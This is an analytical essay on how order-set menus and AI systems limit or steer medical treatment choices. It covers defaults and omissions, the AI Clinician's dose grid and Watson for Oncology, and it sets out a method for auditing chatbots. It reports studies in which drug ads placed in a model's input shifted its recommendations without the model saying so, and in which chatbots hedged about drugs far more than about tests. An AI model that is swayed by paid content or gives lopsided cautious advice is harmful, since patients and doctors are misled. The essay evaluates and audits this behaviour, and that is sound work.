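An omission probably has most effect when the menu still contains something that seems good enough, as with the generic pill in the worked example. The hospital that removed combination opioids added other painkillers in their place, and the Bristol template still listed other fluids that did much the same job as starch. By contrast, a doctor who wants a daily blood test has no substitute for it, and can get round the missing option by ordering the test again each morning.

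All these hospitals removed familiar options that doctors could still order elsewhere, usually because they thought doctors were ordering too much. The results may not apply to a new treatment that the menu never listed. Leaving it out could have a larger effect, because doctors who have not heard of it cannot look for it. A before-and-after study would not detect this effect, because no one had ordered the treatment before.

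### The number of options

A menu setter may defend a short list on the grounds that too many choices lead doctors to stick with what they are doing. The usual source for this is *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* (Redelmeier and Shafir, 1995), a study that posted written cases to doctors. In one case, 287 family doctors considered a patient with hip osteoarthritis who was already going to be referred to a surgeon. Half could also start the patient on one new drug, and the other half could choose between two. In the one-drug group, 72% prescribed a drug, compared with 53% in the two-drug group.

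Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some doctors found it hard to choose between two similar drugs, and so prescribed neither. They found the same pattern among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding which patients should have surgery first, and among 41 Ontario legislators deciding whether to close a hospital. Even so, they cautioned in their article that such effects are "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions" (quoted in Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*).

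Thirty years later, *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* found the opposite. In this randomised trial, 402 American doctors considered two written cases online. One was an updated version of the hip case. In the other, a patient with back pain had asked for more oxycodone, and doctors saw an alert suggesting either one anti-inflammatory drug or several similar ones instead.

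| Case | Left the existing plan, one alternative | Left the existing plan, two or more alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both | 44.0% | 62.1% |

Careless answers could explain part of this result. If every doctor had picked at random, adding a second alternative would have raised the share who left the existing plan from one half to two-thirds. That 17-point rise is larger than the one in the hip case. But in the back-pain case, the share was 25 points higher when doctors saw two alternatives instead of one, more than random choice alone could produce. Random choice would also have raised the share further with three or four alternatives, but the actual share stayed about the same.

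A better explanation is that doctors took the list as a recommendation. An alert that lists several anti-inflammatory drugs may look like stronger advice to avoid the opioid than one that lists a single drug. A second drug also gives doctors who dislike the first an alternative. The 1995 case had no alert, and its two drugs may have seemed so alike that doctors saw no good reason to choose either.

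This cannot fully reconcile the studies, because the 2025 trial reused the hip case without an alert and still found a rise. The newer version specified exact doses and used current drugs, which may have made the choice easier. The original effect may also not replicate reliably. Roswarski (2001), in *Human decision-making in medicine*, tested the hip case on 190 physicians and found no difference between offering one drug and offering two. By contrast, *The Context of Available Options Affects Health Care Decisions* tested 393 psychiatrists, gynaecologists and nurse managers on cases from their own fields. Participants chose a given option more often when it appeared with two alternatives than with one, as Redelmeier and Shafir would have predicted.

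The 2025 trial also has a weakness, an unexplained sex imbalance between its groups. Women made up 58% of the doctors who saw one alternative and 41% of those who saw more, a difference that random assignment would produce in fewer than 1 in 500 trials. The researchers excluded 49 people after assignment for answering too fast or failing checks, which may have contributed to the imbalance. The main analysis did not adjust for sex. There is no obvious reason the imbalance would reverse the result, but it makes repeating the trial worthwhile.

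All these studies used hypothetical patients. Nobody can yet predict whether a second reasonable alternative will make doctors more or less likely to change a treatment plan. A vendor that leaves out a good treatment to avoid overwhelming doctors should have to show that its own users are overwhelmed.

### Grouping, decoys and order

The 2025 trial may really have measured the effect of grouping. Its researchers suggest that doctors might have seen the choice as opioids against anti-inflammatory drugs, in which case each extra anti-inflammatory drug gave that side another line on the screen. They cite an experiment in which Tannenbaum and colleagues asked primary care clinicians to treat imaginary patients with respiratory infections. Some menus listed the more aggressive drugs separately, and others put them on a single line. Clinicians were about 11 percentage points less likely to choose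 an aggressive drug when the menu grouped them. Only 84 clinicians took part, so the true effect could be as small as 3 points or as large as 20.

A reviewer who checks only whether every treatment is available would miss this kind of difference.

A decoy is an inferior option that makes a similar, better one look attractive. In *Are More Options Always Better?*, Schwartz and Chapman (1999) gave 40 trainee doctors three cases and asked them to choose a drug for each. Some trainees saw two drugs, while others also saw a third that was worse than one of those two in every way. Adding the worse drug made trainees more likely to choose the one it resembled.

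Experiments give good reason to doubt that decoys have much effect on ordinary menus. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 experiments with realistic consumer products, such as hotel rooms shown in photographs and drinks that people could taste. None showed the decoy effect, but it did appear when people compared numbers. In one experiment, people chose between a safe bet and a risky one. A decoy raised the share choosing the risky bet from 14% to 28% when the odds appeared as percentages, but only from 24% to 26% when a shaded wheel showed the odds.

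Most order sets list treatments by name, so a decoy would probably have little effect there. It could have more effect in a table that gives each drug's success rate, side-effect rate and price, because that format resembles the one used in experiments where decoys worked. An auditor should ask why such a table includes a drug that is worse than another in every column.

There is little evidence on how the order of a list affects doctors' choices. Other causes may have contributed to the results in both the comparison of English record systems and the American hospital's rearranged fluid list. Order probably matters most when doctors are searching quickly and the first result looks close enough, but no trial cited here measures the size of the effect.

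Changes to wording have had modest effects. One emergency department relabelled the urine tests on its quick list to ask whether the patient had symptoms of infection, which cut urine cultures by about 3 per 100 orders, according to Raban and colleagues. Displaying prices has had mixed results. Of the four studies in the review that showed doctors the cost of tests or scans, two found that doctors ordered fewer tests (9% and 15% fewer), and two, including the only randomised trial, found no overall change.

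### The dispute over average effects

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges in health, food, finance and other fields, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If half of people would choose an option without a nudge, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 69%.

The same year, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data in a paper titled *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Researchers and journals are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect. The problem is worst for small studies, which reach statistical significance only if the effect they find is large. Maier and colleagues used statistical models to estimate how far missing results had inflated the average. Their corrected average was 0.04, which would raise a share of 50% to only about 52%. Plausible values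 ran from zero to 0.14.

Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, but judged it to be moderate. The corrected figure is inexact too, because it depends on assumptions about unpublished studies. The average probably should be much lower than the original estimate, but neither figure is a good guide to the effect of a particular menu. The studies tested interventions ranging from reminders to automatic enrolment, and, as Maier and colleagues point out, some of these could have large effects even if the average is near zero.

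Publication bias is also likely in the medical studies, because a hospital that changes an order set and sees no effect has little reason to publish the result. The reversal at Hershey is strong evidence that the default mattered there, but it doesn't show that a 52-point rise is typical. The Bronx trial is a better guide to the typical effect for opioids, because its researchers published their plan in advance and had a comparison group.

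### Which features to check first

Someone with limited time should check the features of a menu in roughly this order.

1. **Pre-selected orders and quantities.** Start with tests, add-ons and interchangeable products, where doctors have little reason to refuse and take-up can exceed half.
2. **Missing options that have a close substitute on the list.** Doctors are least likely to look elsewhere for these. Include treatments too new for most users to know.
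3. **Groups.** Look for several products on one line while a rival category gets a line for each.
4. **Comparison tables with numbers.** Check for options that are worse than a neighbour in every respect.
5. **Order, labels and prices.** Check the first search result before the rest, especially if two options have similar names.

The take-up formula can be used to estimate the harm from a default. In the worked example, the branded pill was worth 1 point less to the patient than the generic one and earned the setter 4 more. Suppose 30% of doctors would choose the branded pill anyway, and half of the rest switch to it when it is pre-selected. Another 35% of patients then get the branded pill, so the average patient loses 0.35 points and the setter gains 1.4 points per patient. If 90% of doctors would choose it anyway, another 5% of patients get it, and the average loss is 0.05 points.

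The effect is therefore likely to be small when practice already matches the default, when doctors have firm views about the choice, when they can easily order what is missing, or when the change only adds information. In one hospital, for example, a reminder to nurses about flu vaccination made no detectable difference. Adding a pre-selected vaccine order for doctors coincided with a rise in vaccination to 36%, from under 5% among comparison patients the year before.

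Small effects can still matter at scale. A rise of 7.6 points across a million prescriptions would change 76,000 of them.

When a default has been in place for years, current orders are a poor guide to what doctors would choose without it. At Hershey, doctors ordered a platelet count with 59.4% of transfusions while the box was ticked by default, and with 7.5% after the hospital unticked it. A vendor therefore can't show that a default only saves doctors a click by pointing out that most of them already order the pre-selected test.

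## Finding the limits on what an AI system can recommend

A doctor can see the boxes in an order set, but the limits on an AI system's advice may lie in its code, its training data or instructions that users never see. There are five main places to look.

| Where the limit sits | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit list of actions | A grid of drug doses | Read the list in the code or technical paper, along with any rule that removes entries |
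| Training examples from one institution | Cancer treatments chosen at one hospital | Ask whose decisions supplied the examples and when; try cases from elsewhere |
| A library of source documents | A chatbot that answers from stored guidelines | Get a dated index; add a document that recommends a missing option and rerun the case |
| Operator instructions | "Discuss only treatments this clinic offers" | Read the full text; rerun the case without it |
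| Caution learned in training | A chatbot that warns about drugs but not about tests | Compare how it discusses each option across many conversations |

### An explicit list: the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, a research system that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, recommended treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It could recommend 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

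The system used reinforcement learning, a method that estimates which actions tend to lead to a good outcome. Its developers trained it on data from 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system and described how it worked in *Trajectory Inspection*. The software split each patient's records into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, called states. It then estimated what happened to patients in each state after each action. Surviving for 90 days counted as +100 and dying as −100, and the system recommended the action with the highest expected score.

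Treatment for sepsis can also involve antibiotics and mechanical ventilation, but neither was on the grid. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), which used an earlier version of the grid, chose fluids and vasopressors because both are very important and doctors disagree about when and how much to give. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) adds that a larger action space needs more data. Adding a third drug with five dose levels would increase the number of actions from 25 to 125, and many of the 25 are already rare. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) rebuilt the grid from intensive care records and counted how often each action occurred. About 86% of the 46,708 records involved no vasopressor, so the 20 actions that include one made up the other 14%.

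The grid also left out differences within the two treatments it covered. It used the total volume of fluid, so it could not have recommended that the Bristol unit switch from starch to a salt solution. For vasopressors, it used the highest dose in each four-hour block, so a brief dose looked the same as a sustained one.

The AI Clinician also could not recommend gathering more information. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to choose treatments for real past cases with the system's advice. Eleven said a useful next step would be a bedside check, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help.

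Leaving treatments out can also distort the ranking of those that remain. Ji and colleagues describe a man who collapsed with lung cancer, pneumonia and fluid around one lung. He improved quickly after doctors drained more than a litre through a chest tube, but he later died of his lung disease. In every simulation from the rebuilt model, he survived for 90 days on fluids and vasopressors alone. A model with no record of chest tubes may attribute any benefit from them to fluids and vasopressors. The earlier worked example ruled out this problem by assuming a perfect ranker.

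### How the choice of doses changes the advice

Each level on the AI Clinician's grid, apart from zero, covered a quarter of the nonzero doses in the records. Most four-hour fluid doses were small, so most of the fluid levels were small too. The third level was 75 ml over four hours, which one clinician in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues compared to "sprinkling water on her".

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used a grid of the same shape but set the boundaries at clinically meaningful doses. For a four-hour block, its lowest nonzero fluid level ran up to 500 ml, which would include the AI Clinician's third level, and its highest began at 2,000 ml. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) used a grid of 30 actions, and its five fluid levels divided only the doses above zero.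 It therefore seems to have had no option for giving no fluid, although too much fluid can harm these patients.

The length of the time block also affects the advice. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained a similar model with one-hour and four-hour blocks. The longer blocks raised the frequency of vasopressor recommendations by 40% and cut recommendations for fluid alone by 34%. When the researchers changed the part of the model that summarises a patient's history, longer blocks instead mainly increased recommendations for high doses of fluid. The patients and the doctors' decisions were the same in every version, so a buyer should ask whether a system's advice holds under other reasonable settings.

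The system could recommend only some of the actions in the grid. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) said that they had limited it to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But Ji and colleagues found that the filter removed an action only if it appeared fewer than five times in a state. The system could therefore still give some odd advice.

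In one state, the system recommended an action that doctors had taken for only six patients. It did so because all six survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who got the most common treatment. This is very weak evidence, because all six would survive about 60% of the time even if the two treatments worked equally well. Other states had the same problem. Across the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, the most common treatment included a vasopressor in only one, but the system recommended a vasopressor in 87.

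Komorowski and colleagues said in the same reply that four-hour blocks were "quite coarse" and that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use. Later researchers still mostly used four-hour blocks. Sun and Tang compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours. One- and two-hour blocks gave the best overall results in one of their two training setups, but they could test this only on past records.

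The AI Clinician is now mainly of historical interest, but its grid is still in use. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses the same 25 combinations, with different dose boundaries. Other projects add some of the treatments the grid left out. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* includes diuretics, which remove excess fluid, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a separate model for steroids in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. A hospital that ran a steroid model beside a fluid model would still have no way for the software to weigh one treatment against the other. These successors are also research models, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, calls for tests on new patients before such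 models guide treatment.

### One institution's choices: Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The system drew on the NCCN's US guidelines and on the centre's own cases. It sorted treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended", but it could also leave a treatment out.

Hospitals in Asia compared the advice of Watson for Oncology with the decisions of their own teams of cancer specialists. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine such studies, seven of which gave full results for a total of 1,738 patients. Watson rated the team's choice "Recommended" for 55% of patients, "For consideration" for 29% and "Not recommended" for 10%. For the other 6%, the team's choice was not available in Watson.

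Most studies counted either of the first two ratings as agreement. By that measure, agreement was 89% for breast cancer but only 58% for stomach cancer, where surgery and follow-up treatment differ considerably between China and the United States. When only "Recommended" treatments count, agreement for stomach cancer falls to 30%.

Results also varied between hospitals. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists the first three rows below, the fourth comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, and the last comes from a study that Zhou and colleagues discuss.

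| Where | Agreement with Watson |
|---|---|
| India | Breast 93%, lung 96%, colon 81%, rectal 93% |
| Thailand | Breast 76%, lung 91%, bowel 89%, stomach 78% |
| China, first comparison | Breast 79%, lung 97% |
| Shanghai | Bowel 91% |
| China, later lung study | Lung 66% |

In the later lung study, doctors often prescribed icotinib and Endostar, two drugs developed in China that Watson did not offer. They calculated that adding both would raise agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%, so the two missing drugs accounted for about four-fifths of the disagreement.

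Even the 65.8% figure overstates agreement. The researchers began with 182 patients and excluded 33 whose cases Watson did not support. Counting those 33 as disagreements would lower the figure to about 54%. An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing what happened to the cases that the system could not handle.

Watson also recommended treatments that patients could not get. Some drugs it suggested for breast and colon cancer were not on sale in China. Some Chinese patients could not afford trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, and Korea's national insurance did not cover regorafenib, a drug for advanced rectal cancer. The formula for the loss from the menu assumes that every listed option is feasible, so an auditor needs to remove such treatments from the menu before using the formula.

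Some disagreements were unrelated to the country. In one, Watson ruled out a chemotherapy combination for a patient with colon cancer because of a single poor kidney test result. The doctors suspected a temporary problem, repeated the test a week later and gave the treatment.

Agreement is a poor measure of quality because either side may be wrong. A hospital that copied Memorial Sloan Kettering's habits would match Watson's recommendations almost perfectly, even if there were a better treatment that neither recommended. A more useful test would be to have independent specialists judge the disagreements without knowing which recommendation came from the software.

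Watson for Oncology is no longer in use, and people now ask general-purpose language models many medical questions. OpenAI says that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. These models were trained on text about treatments from many countries, so one hospital's habits are less likely to limit what they recommend, but it is harder to see which options they choose from.

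### Source libraries and operator instructions

Many medical chatbots search a library of documents and pass a few matching passages to a language model, which writes the answer. An option can be missing from the answer because no document recommends it, because the relevant document is out of date, or because the search ranks the right passage too low. An auditor can find the first two problems with an index of the library, but needs a log of the passages that reached the model to find the third.

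An operator, the company that builds a product on someone else's model, normally gives the model written instructions, called a system prompt, that users do not see. An instruction to discuss only the treatments a clinic offers would have much the same effect as deleting the others from a list, and it might also stop the model from mentioning that other treatments exist.

Instructions do not override everything the model learned in training. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) sent patients' messages to six language models under two system prompts, one for an assistant preparing patients for a visit and the other for a medical consultant. Under both prompts, all six models recommended tests much more freely than drugs. Neither prompt restricted which treatments the models could recommend, though, so the comparison does not show what an operator could do by imposing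 such restrictions.

### Trained-in caution: an experiment in a Chinese hospital

The comparison of six models was part of a much larger study. In June 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's caution affects the treatment patients get. They worked with a startup that had adapted a general-purpose language model for healthcare, and with a public hospital in Sichuan, where a visit to the doctor lasts about nine minutes.

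The researchers randomly chose 117 of the hospital's 179 doctors. A random half of the online appointments with those doctors came with a link to the chatbot. These appointments led to 11,666 completed visits, 5,828 of them with access. Another 6,010 visits were to the remaining 62 doctors, whose patients never had access. Patients used the chatbot before 998 visits, or 17.1% of those with access.

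The chatbot brought up most of the options itself. Patients mentioned medication in 11% of their messages and tests in 9%, but the chatbot raised each in more than 58% of its replies. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to classify how the chatbot discussed each one.

| Topic | Recommended without any caution | Included a caution |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% of mentions | 3.3% |
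| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 87.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 90.8% |

Patients' treatment changed in the same direction. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%. Prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.2 points and antibiotic prescriptions by 1.5 points. The share of visits with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Total spending did not change detectably.

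Only 17.1% of patients with access used the chatbot, so the effect on those who did must have been larger than the average effect. Dividing the average effects by that share gives a fall of about 27 points in prescriptions and a rise of about 16 in testing. This assumes that the offer had no effect on patients who ignored it, which is plausible for a link and a reminder message.

The effects were larger among doctors who said they welcomed patients' own research. Doctors did not change how they treated patients without access to the chatbot, and once the experiment ended their prescribing and testing returned to normal. Patients who had been offered the chatbot were still slightly more likely to have a test three to six months later, but this result was only marginally significant.

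### Whether developers' liability explains the caution

Chen and colleagues argue that the chatbot's advice reflects developers' fear of being sued. A developer could face a claim if its model recommends a drug that harms someone. It faces little risk if the model recommends an unnecessary test, which the patient or the health system pays for.

Chen and colleagues have two main pieces of evidence. First, in its published guidelines at the time, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as one of the aims, and told models to give medical information but not definitive advice. Second, all six models in the comparison recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, but the share for medication ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues reason that if the caution simply reflected medical evidence, it would not vary so much between models.

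The variation is good evidence that developers' choices affect how cautious a model is, but it does not show why they made those choices. A developer worried only about patients might also train a model to be careful about drugs, and Chen and colleagues accept that the safeguards also protect users.

Ordinary medical practice could also explain much of the pattern. A careful doctor who could not examine a patient would probably suggest a test before an antibiotic. Medical writing also tends to attach more warnings to drugs than to blood tests, and models learn from that writing. The only tendency all six models shared, readily recommending tests, is as consistent with this explanation as with fear of liability.

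It is also unclear whether the chatbot's caution caused the changes in treatment. The experiment compared patients who had a chatbot with patients who had none, and any source of good information might have made patients less likely to ask for drugs they did not need. Chen and colleagues say it is also possible that doctors ordered more tests to protect themselves from better-informed patients, but they think this less likely because testing rose mainly among doctors who welcomed patients' input. Randomly giving patients a cautious or less cautious version of the same chatbot would separate the effect of the caution from that of the information.

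Liability is therefore plausibly part of the reason for the lopsided advice, though nobody yet knows how much it contributes. The lopsidedness matters to someone mapping a system's option menu, whatever its cause.

Chen and colleagues do not say whether patients were better or worse off. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but some patients may have needed them. The extra tests may have found illnesses or wasted money. Among patients who answered a survey, 84.5% of those with access meant to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of those without it, which could be good or bad depending on the advice. Patients with access were also slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but people may stay away because they have recovered or because they are dissatisfied. To settle the question, independent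 doctors would need to judge from the records which prescriptions and tests were appropriate.

### Order, wording and familiar names

A language model can favour one option over another even when nobody has paid for it. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash) to recommend skincare products from lists of one real brand and nine invented ones. When all ten had the same price, rating and description, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials.

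This preference was easy to overcome. When an invented brand was clearly better, the models chose the real one less than 5% of the time. Chu and Hou estimate that an extra 0.075 stars in average rating would be enough for the models to choose an invented brand half the time. But the models differed widely. With the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 92% of the time, while Claude Sonnet chose it 22% of the time.

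Across a larger set of trials, product details explained 82.4% of the variation in the models' rankings, position in the list 6.5% and brand 1.2%. These shares depend on how much the researchers varied each feature. If the products had been more alike, position and brand would have explained more.

Wording had a large effect. With identical products, the models normally chose an invented brand about 4% of the time. A made-up claim of clinical evidence raised this to 73%, while claims that stock was running out raised it only to 12%. Stronger claims did not always work better. With the most aggressive version, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 92.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet chose it 8.8% of the time, down from 55% with a more moderate claim.

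These were consumer products, and the models may respond differently to medicines. The result for identical products is still a concern wherever treatments appear equivalent. A new drug might lose out to an older one with the same trial results simply because the older one appears more often in the model's training data. The effect of wording matters most for systems that use manufacturers' descriptions. An auditor can check for both effects by swapping the names, shuffling the list and rewriting the descriptions in the same neutral style.

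### Mapping the menu of a system that writes free text

A language model has no fixed list of options, but a treatment that almost never appears in its answers to a certain kind of question is effectively not an option for the people asking that question. An auditor can find such treatments by recording which ones never appear in the system's answers.

1. Write a reference list of feasible options without using the system. Take it from at least two guidelines with different funders, and ask a specialist what they omit.
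2. Write several realistic cases for each option, including some in which it would be the best choice. Do not name any options in the question.
3. Run each case many times, starting a new conversation each time.
4. Record every option in every answer, counting brand names, generic names and drug classes together. Use the categories from the Chinese study: recommended without caution, recommended with caution, caution only, or mentioned with neither. Add a fifth for options that do not appear.

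The number of runs matters because a rare option can be absent by chance. If an option appears in a share p of answers, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A treatment that appears in 3% of answers to a case has about a 5% chance of being absent from 100 runs. So if a treatment does not appear in 100 runs, it probably appears in fewer than 3% of answers to that case. If it does not appear in 30 runs, it probably appears in fewer than about 10%.

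The next step is finding out why an option is missing. If a system never names physical therapy for back pain, for example, the auditor can ask about it directly. A poor or confused answer suggests a gap in the training data or the library. A refusal suggests an instruction or a caution learned in training. If the system describes physical therapy accurately and calls it suitable, it has the information but does not offer it unprompted. Calling it suitable is not evidence of what the system prefers, because language models often agree with whatever the user suggests.

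The auditor can then change one part of the system at a time. If physical therapy appears when the auditor removes the operator's instructions, the operator set the limit. If it appears only after the auditor adds a document to the library, the library was too narrow. If it stays missing in other products built on the same model but appears with a different model, the developer's training is the likely cause. A full audit adds more controls, but a vendor can run these tests in a few days.

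An audit based on a reference list will not find an option that the list omits. For example, an auditor who used only American guidelines would not have noticed that icotinib was missing from Watson.

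## Testing whether payment changes an AI system's advice

A system that can name every feasible treatment may still name one more often because a company has paid. How easily this can happen depends partly on the system's source of revenue.

Some clinical AI tools charge a subscription, while others are free to doctors and funded by advertising. OpenEvidence, which helps doctors search the medical literature, is ad-funded, according to an article quoted by EBSCO, a publisher that sells a subscription tool. On 3 December 2026, the company announced that any US hospital could build OpenEvidence into its EHR free of charge (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The tool would then be in the software doctors use to place orders, as the Practice Fusion alert was. A hospital that accepts the offer should ask whether the built-in version carries ads.

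Companies have begun to sell advertising in general chatbots too. OpenAI started a pilot of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks it was reportedly earning about $100 million a year (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). Google is testing health ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, but the test excludes any ad that must disclose risks and side effects, according to EMARKETER's *Healthcare ads enter Google’s AI Mode in limited test*. That probably keeps out most ads that name a prescription drug.

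### Where the money enters

A paired test, which runs the same case twice with one feature changed, can detect some kinds of commercial influence but not others.

| Arrangement | Who sees the paid material | How to test for an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ad beside the answer | The user only | Show the ad to a random half of users and compare what they prescribe or buy |
| Ad in the text the model reads | The model, and usually the user | Run the same case with and without the ad |
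| Payment for an instruction or a place on the list | The model only | Run the same case with and without the instruction or the change to the list |
| Marketing pages that the system finds online | The model, and users who follow the link | Run the same case with those pages blocked |

If an ad appears only beside the answer, it is never part of the model's input, so the company can truthfully say that the ad did not change the answer. The ad may still change what the doctor does, as the New Jersey insurer's message about preferred brands apparently did. EBSCO points out that medical journal editors have a rule against selling ads next to an article about the same product, and that some AI tools for clinicians now do something similar to what the rule forbids. The comparison is fair, though EBSCO has an obvious interest in making it.

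The separation can also fail by accident. Chatbots usually reread the conversation before each reply. If the software stores the ad there, the model will read it when the user asks the next question.

Companies can also pay for a place on the list. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 US Federal Trade Commission complaint against the company LendEDU as an example of rankings that look objective but depend on payment. Users cannot notice this kind of influence because there is no ad on the screen.

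A clinic can reach patients through a chatbot without paying its developer. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, conditions for which some providers promote stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers, according to the university's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). A ban on chatbot advertising would not stop this, because the clinics only had to publish web pages.

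### An experiment with drug ads

The best evidence on how reading an ad affects a model's advice comes from a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 cases written by physicians, and analysed 258,559 responses. Each model received a case either alone or immediately after a real drug ad, with the same patient details and treatment choices. The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the ad and 35% without it (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*).

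In *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), the ad was clearly labeled and described the product without asking the model to recommend it. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs. By the take-up formula used earlier for defaults, the ad changed about one in five of the answers that would otherwise have named a different drug, assuming it never moved an answer away from the advertised one. That is somewhat more than the share of opioid prescriptions that the new defaults changed in New York.

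The effect varied widely between developers. The ad raised the advertised drug's share by more than 20 percentage points in all three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the study (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), which shows that an ad does not always change a model's advice. The study tested the versions available in February 2026, so each developer's current models may behave differently.

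The effect also varied between cases. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. Two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure. Because the effect varies this much, the number of cases matters more than the number of responses. The study averaged about 650 responses per combination, which is plenty to measure the effect in that case, but 33 cases are a small sample of medicine.

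The experiment compared an ad with no ad, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the sales message. Mentioning a drug just before the question might make a model more likely to choose it, even if the text came from a textbook. A third condition, with a neutral paragraph about the same drug, would separate the effect of the sales message from the effect of the mention. The distinction hardly matters to an operator deciding whether to let its model read ads, because the ad changes the advice either way.

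### Why the change is hard to notice

Most of the change was between drugs that were all suitable for the patient, so a specialist who marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable would give the model the same score with or without the ad. A reviewer who counted how often the model chose each drug would still need to run the cases without the ad to know whether 47.6% was too high.

The models' explanations gave readers little sign that an ad might have affected the advice. In a sample of free-text answers, only 29.9% mentioned the ad. The rate ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models expressed the same confidence whether or not they had seen an ad.

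Answers that recommended the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers. The gap probably overstates how much the models copied, because anyone recommending a drug will mention its advantages, many of which the ad also lists. A better comparison would be with answers recommending the same drug from models that hadn't seen the ad.

Jeannot, who writes for doctors, suggests asking the model for alternatives and for its reason for preferring one of them. Asking for alternatives reminds doctors of the other drugs, but the model's reason is less useful because it may be copied from the ad.

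### How much harm the ads could do

The ads did not clearly increase recommendations for unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This is reassuring, at least for single questions with a short list of answers. When several drugs are equally good for a patient, nothing is lost by choosing the advertised one unless it costs more.

An ad might occasionally improve the advice, because a manufacturer has good reason to publicise favourable trial results quickly. European cardiologists, for example, were slow to recommend SGLT2 inhibitors, including dapagliflozin, for one type of heart failure. But a manufacturer has no reason to publicise a rival's results, and nobody advertises physical therapy or an old generic pill on the same scale.

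Omar and colleagues did not measure whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions, costs or patients' health. Each test used one ad and one question, so the results do not show what happens in a long conversation or when rival companies both advertise. They did not test specialist medical tools, so their figures should not be applied to OpenEvidence. Because the ad was always in the text the model read, the results do not apply to ads that a company keeps out of that text.

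### Advice without any ads

A model that ignores ads may still favour heavily marketed products. Sato and colleagues gave five models more than 177,000 fictional patient scenarios, each specifying a disease and the active ingredient the patient needed, and the models only had to name a product containing that ingredient. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, reports that each ingredient had an average of 5.5 approved products, but one product per ingredient received an average of 97.5% of first choices. Most of these products were brand-name drugs, which often were highly visible in Google searches and had their own Wikipedia pages.

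In a simulation, replacing the real mix of products with the models' choices increased pharmacies' annual drug costs by $55.6 million, roughly eleven times the original total. Real spending would probably rise by much less, because US pharmacists often substitute a generic for a brand. The question may also have encouraged the models to name brands, because generic versions of a drug usually share a name and a brand name is the easiest way to identify a particular product.

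Past marketing may have helped create this preference by filling the training data with brand names, but the study does not show that it did. A brand may also be familiar because it was the first version on sale. The models' preference for a real skincare brand over invented ones is similarly hard to attribute to marketing.

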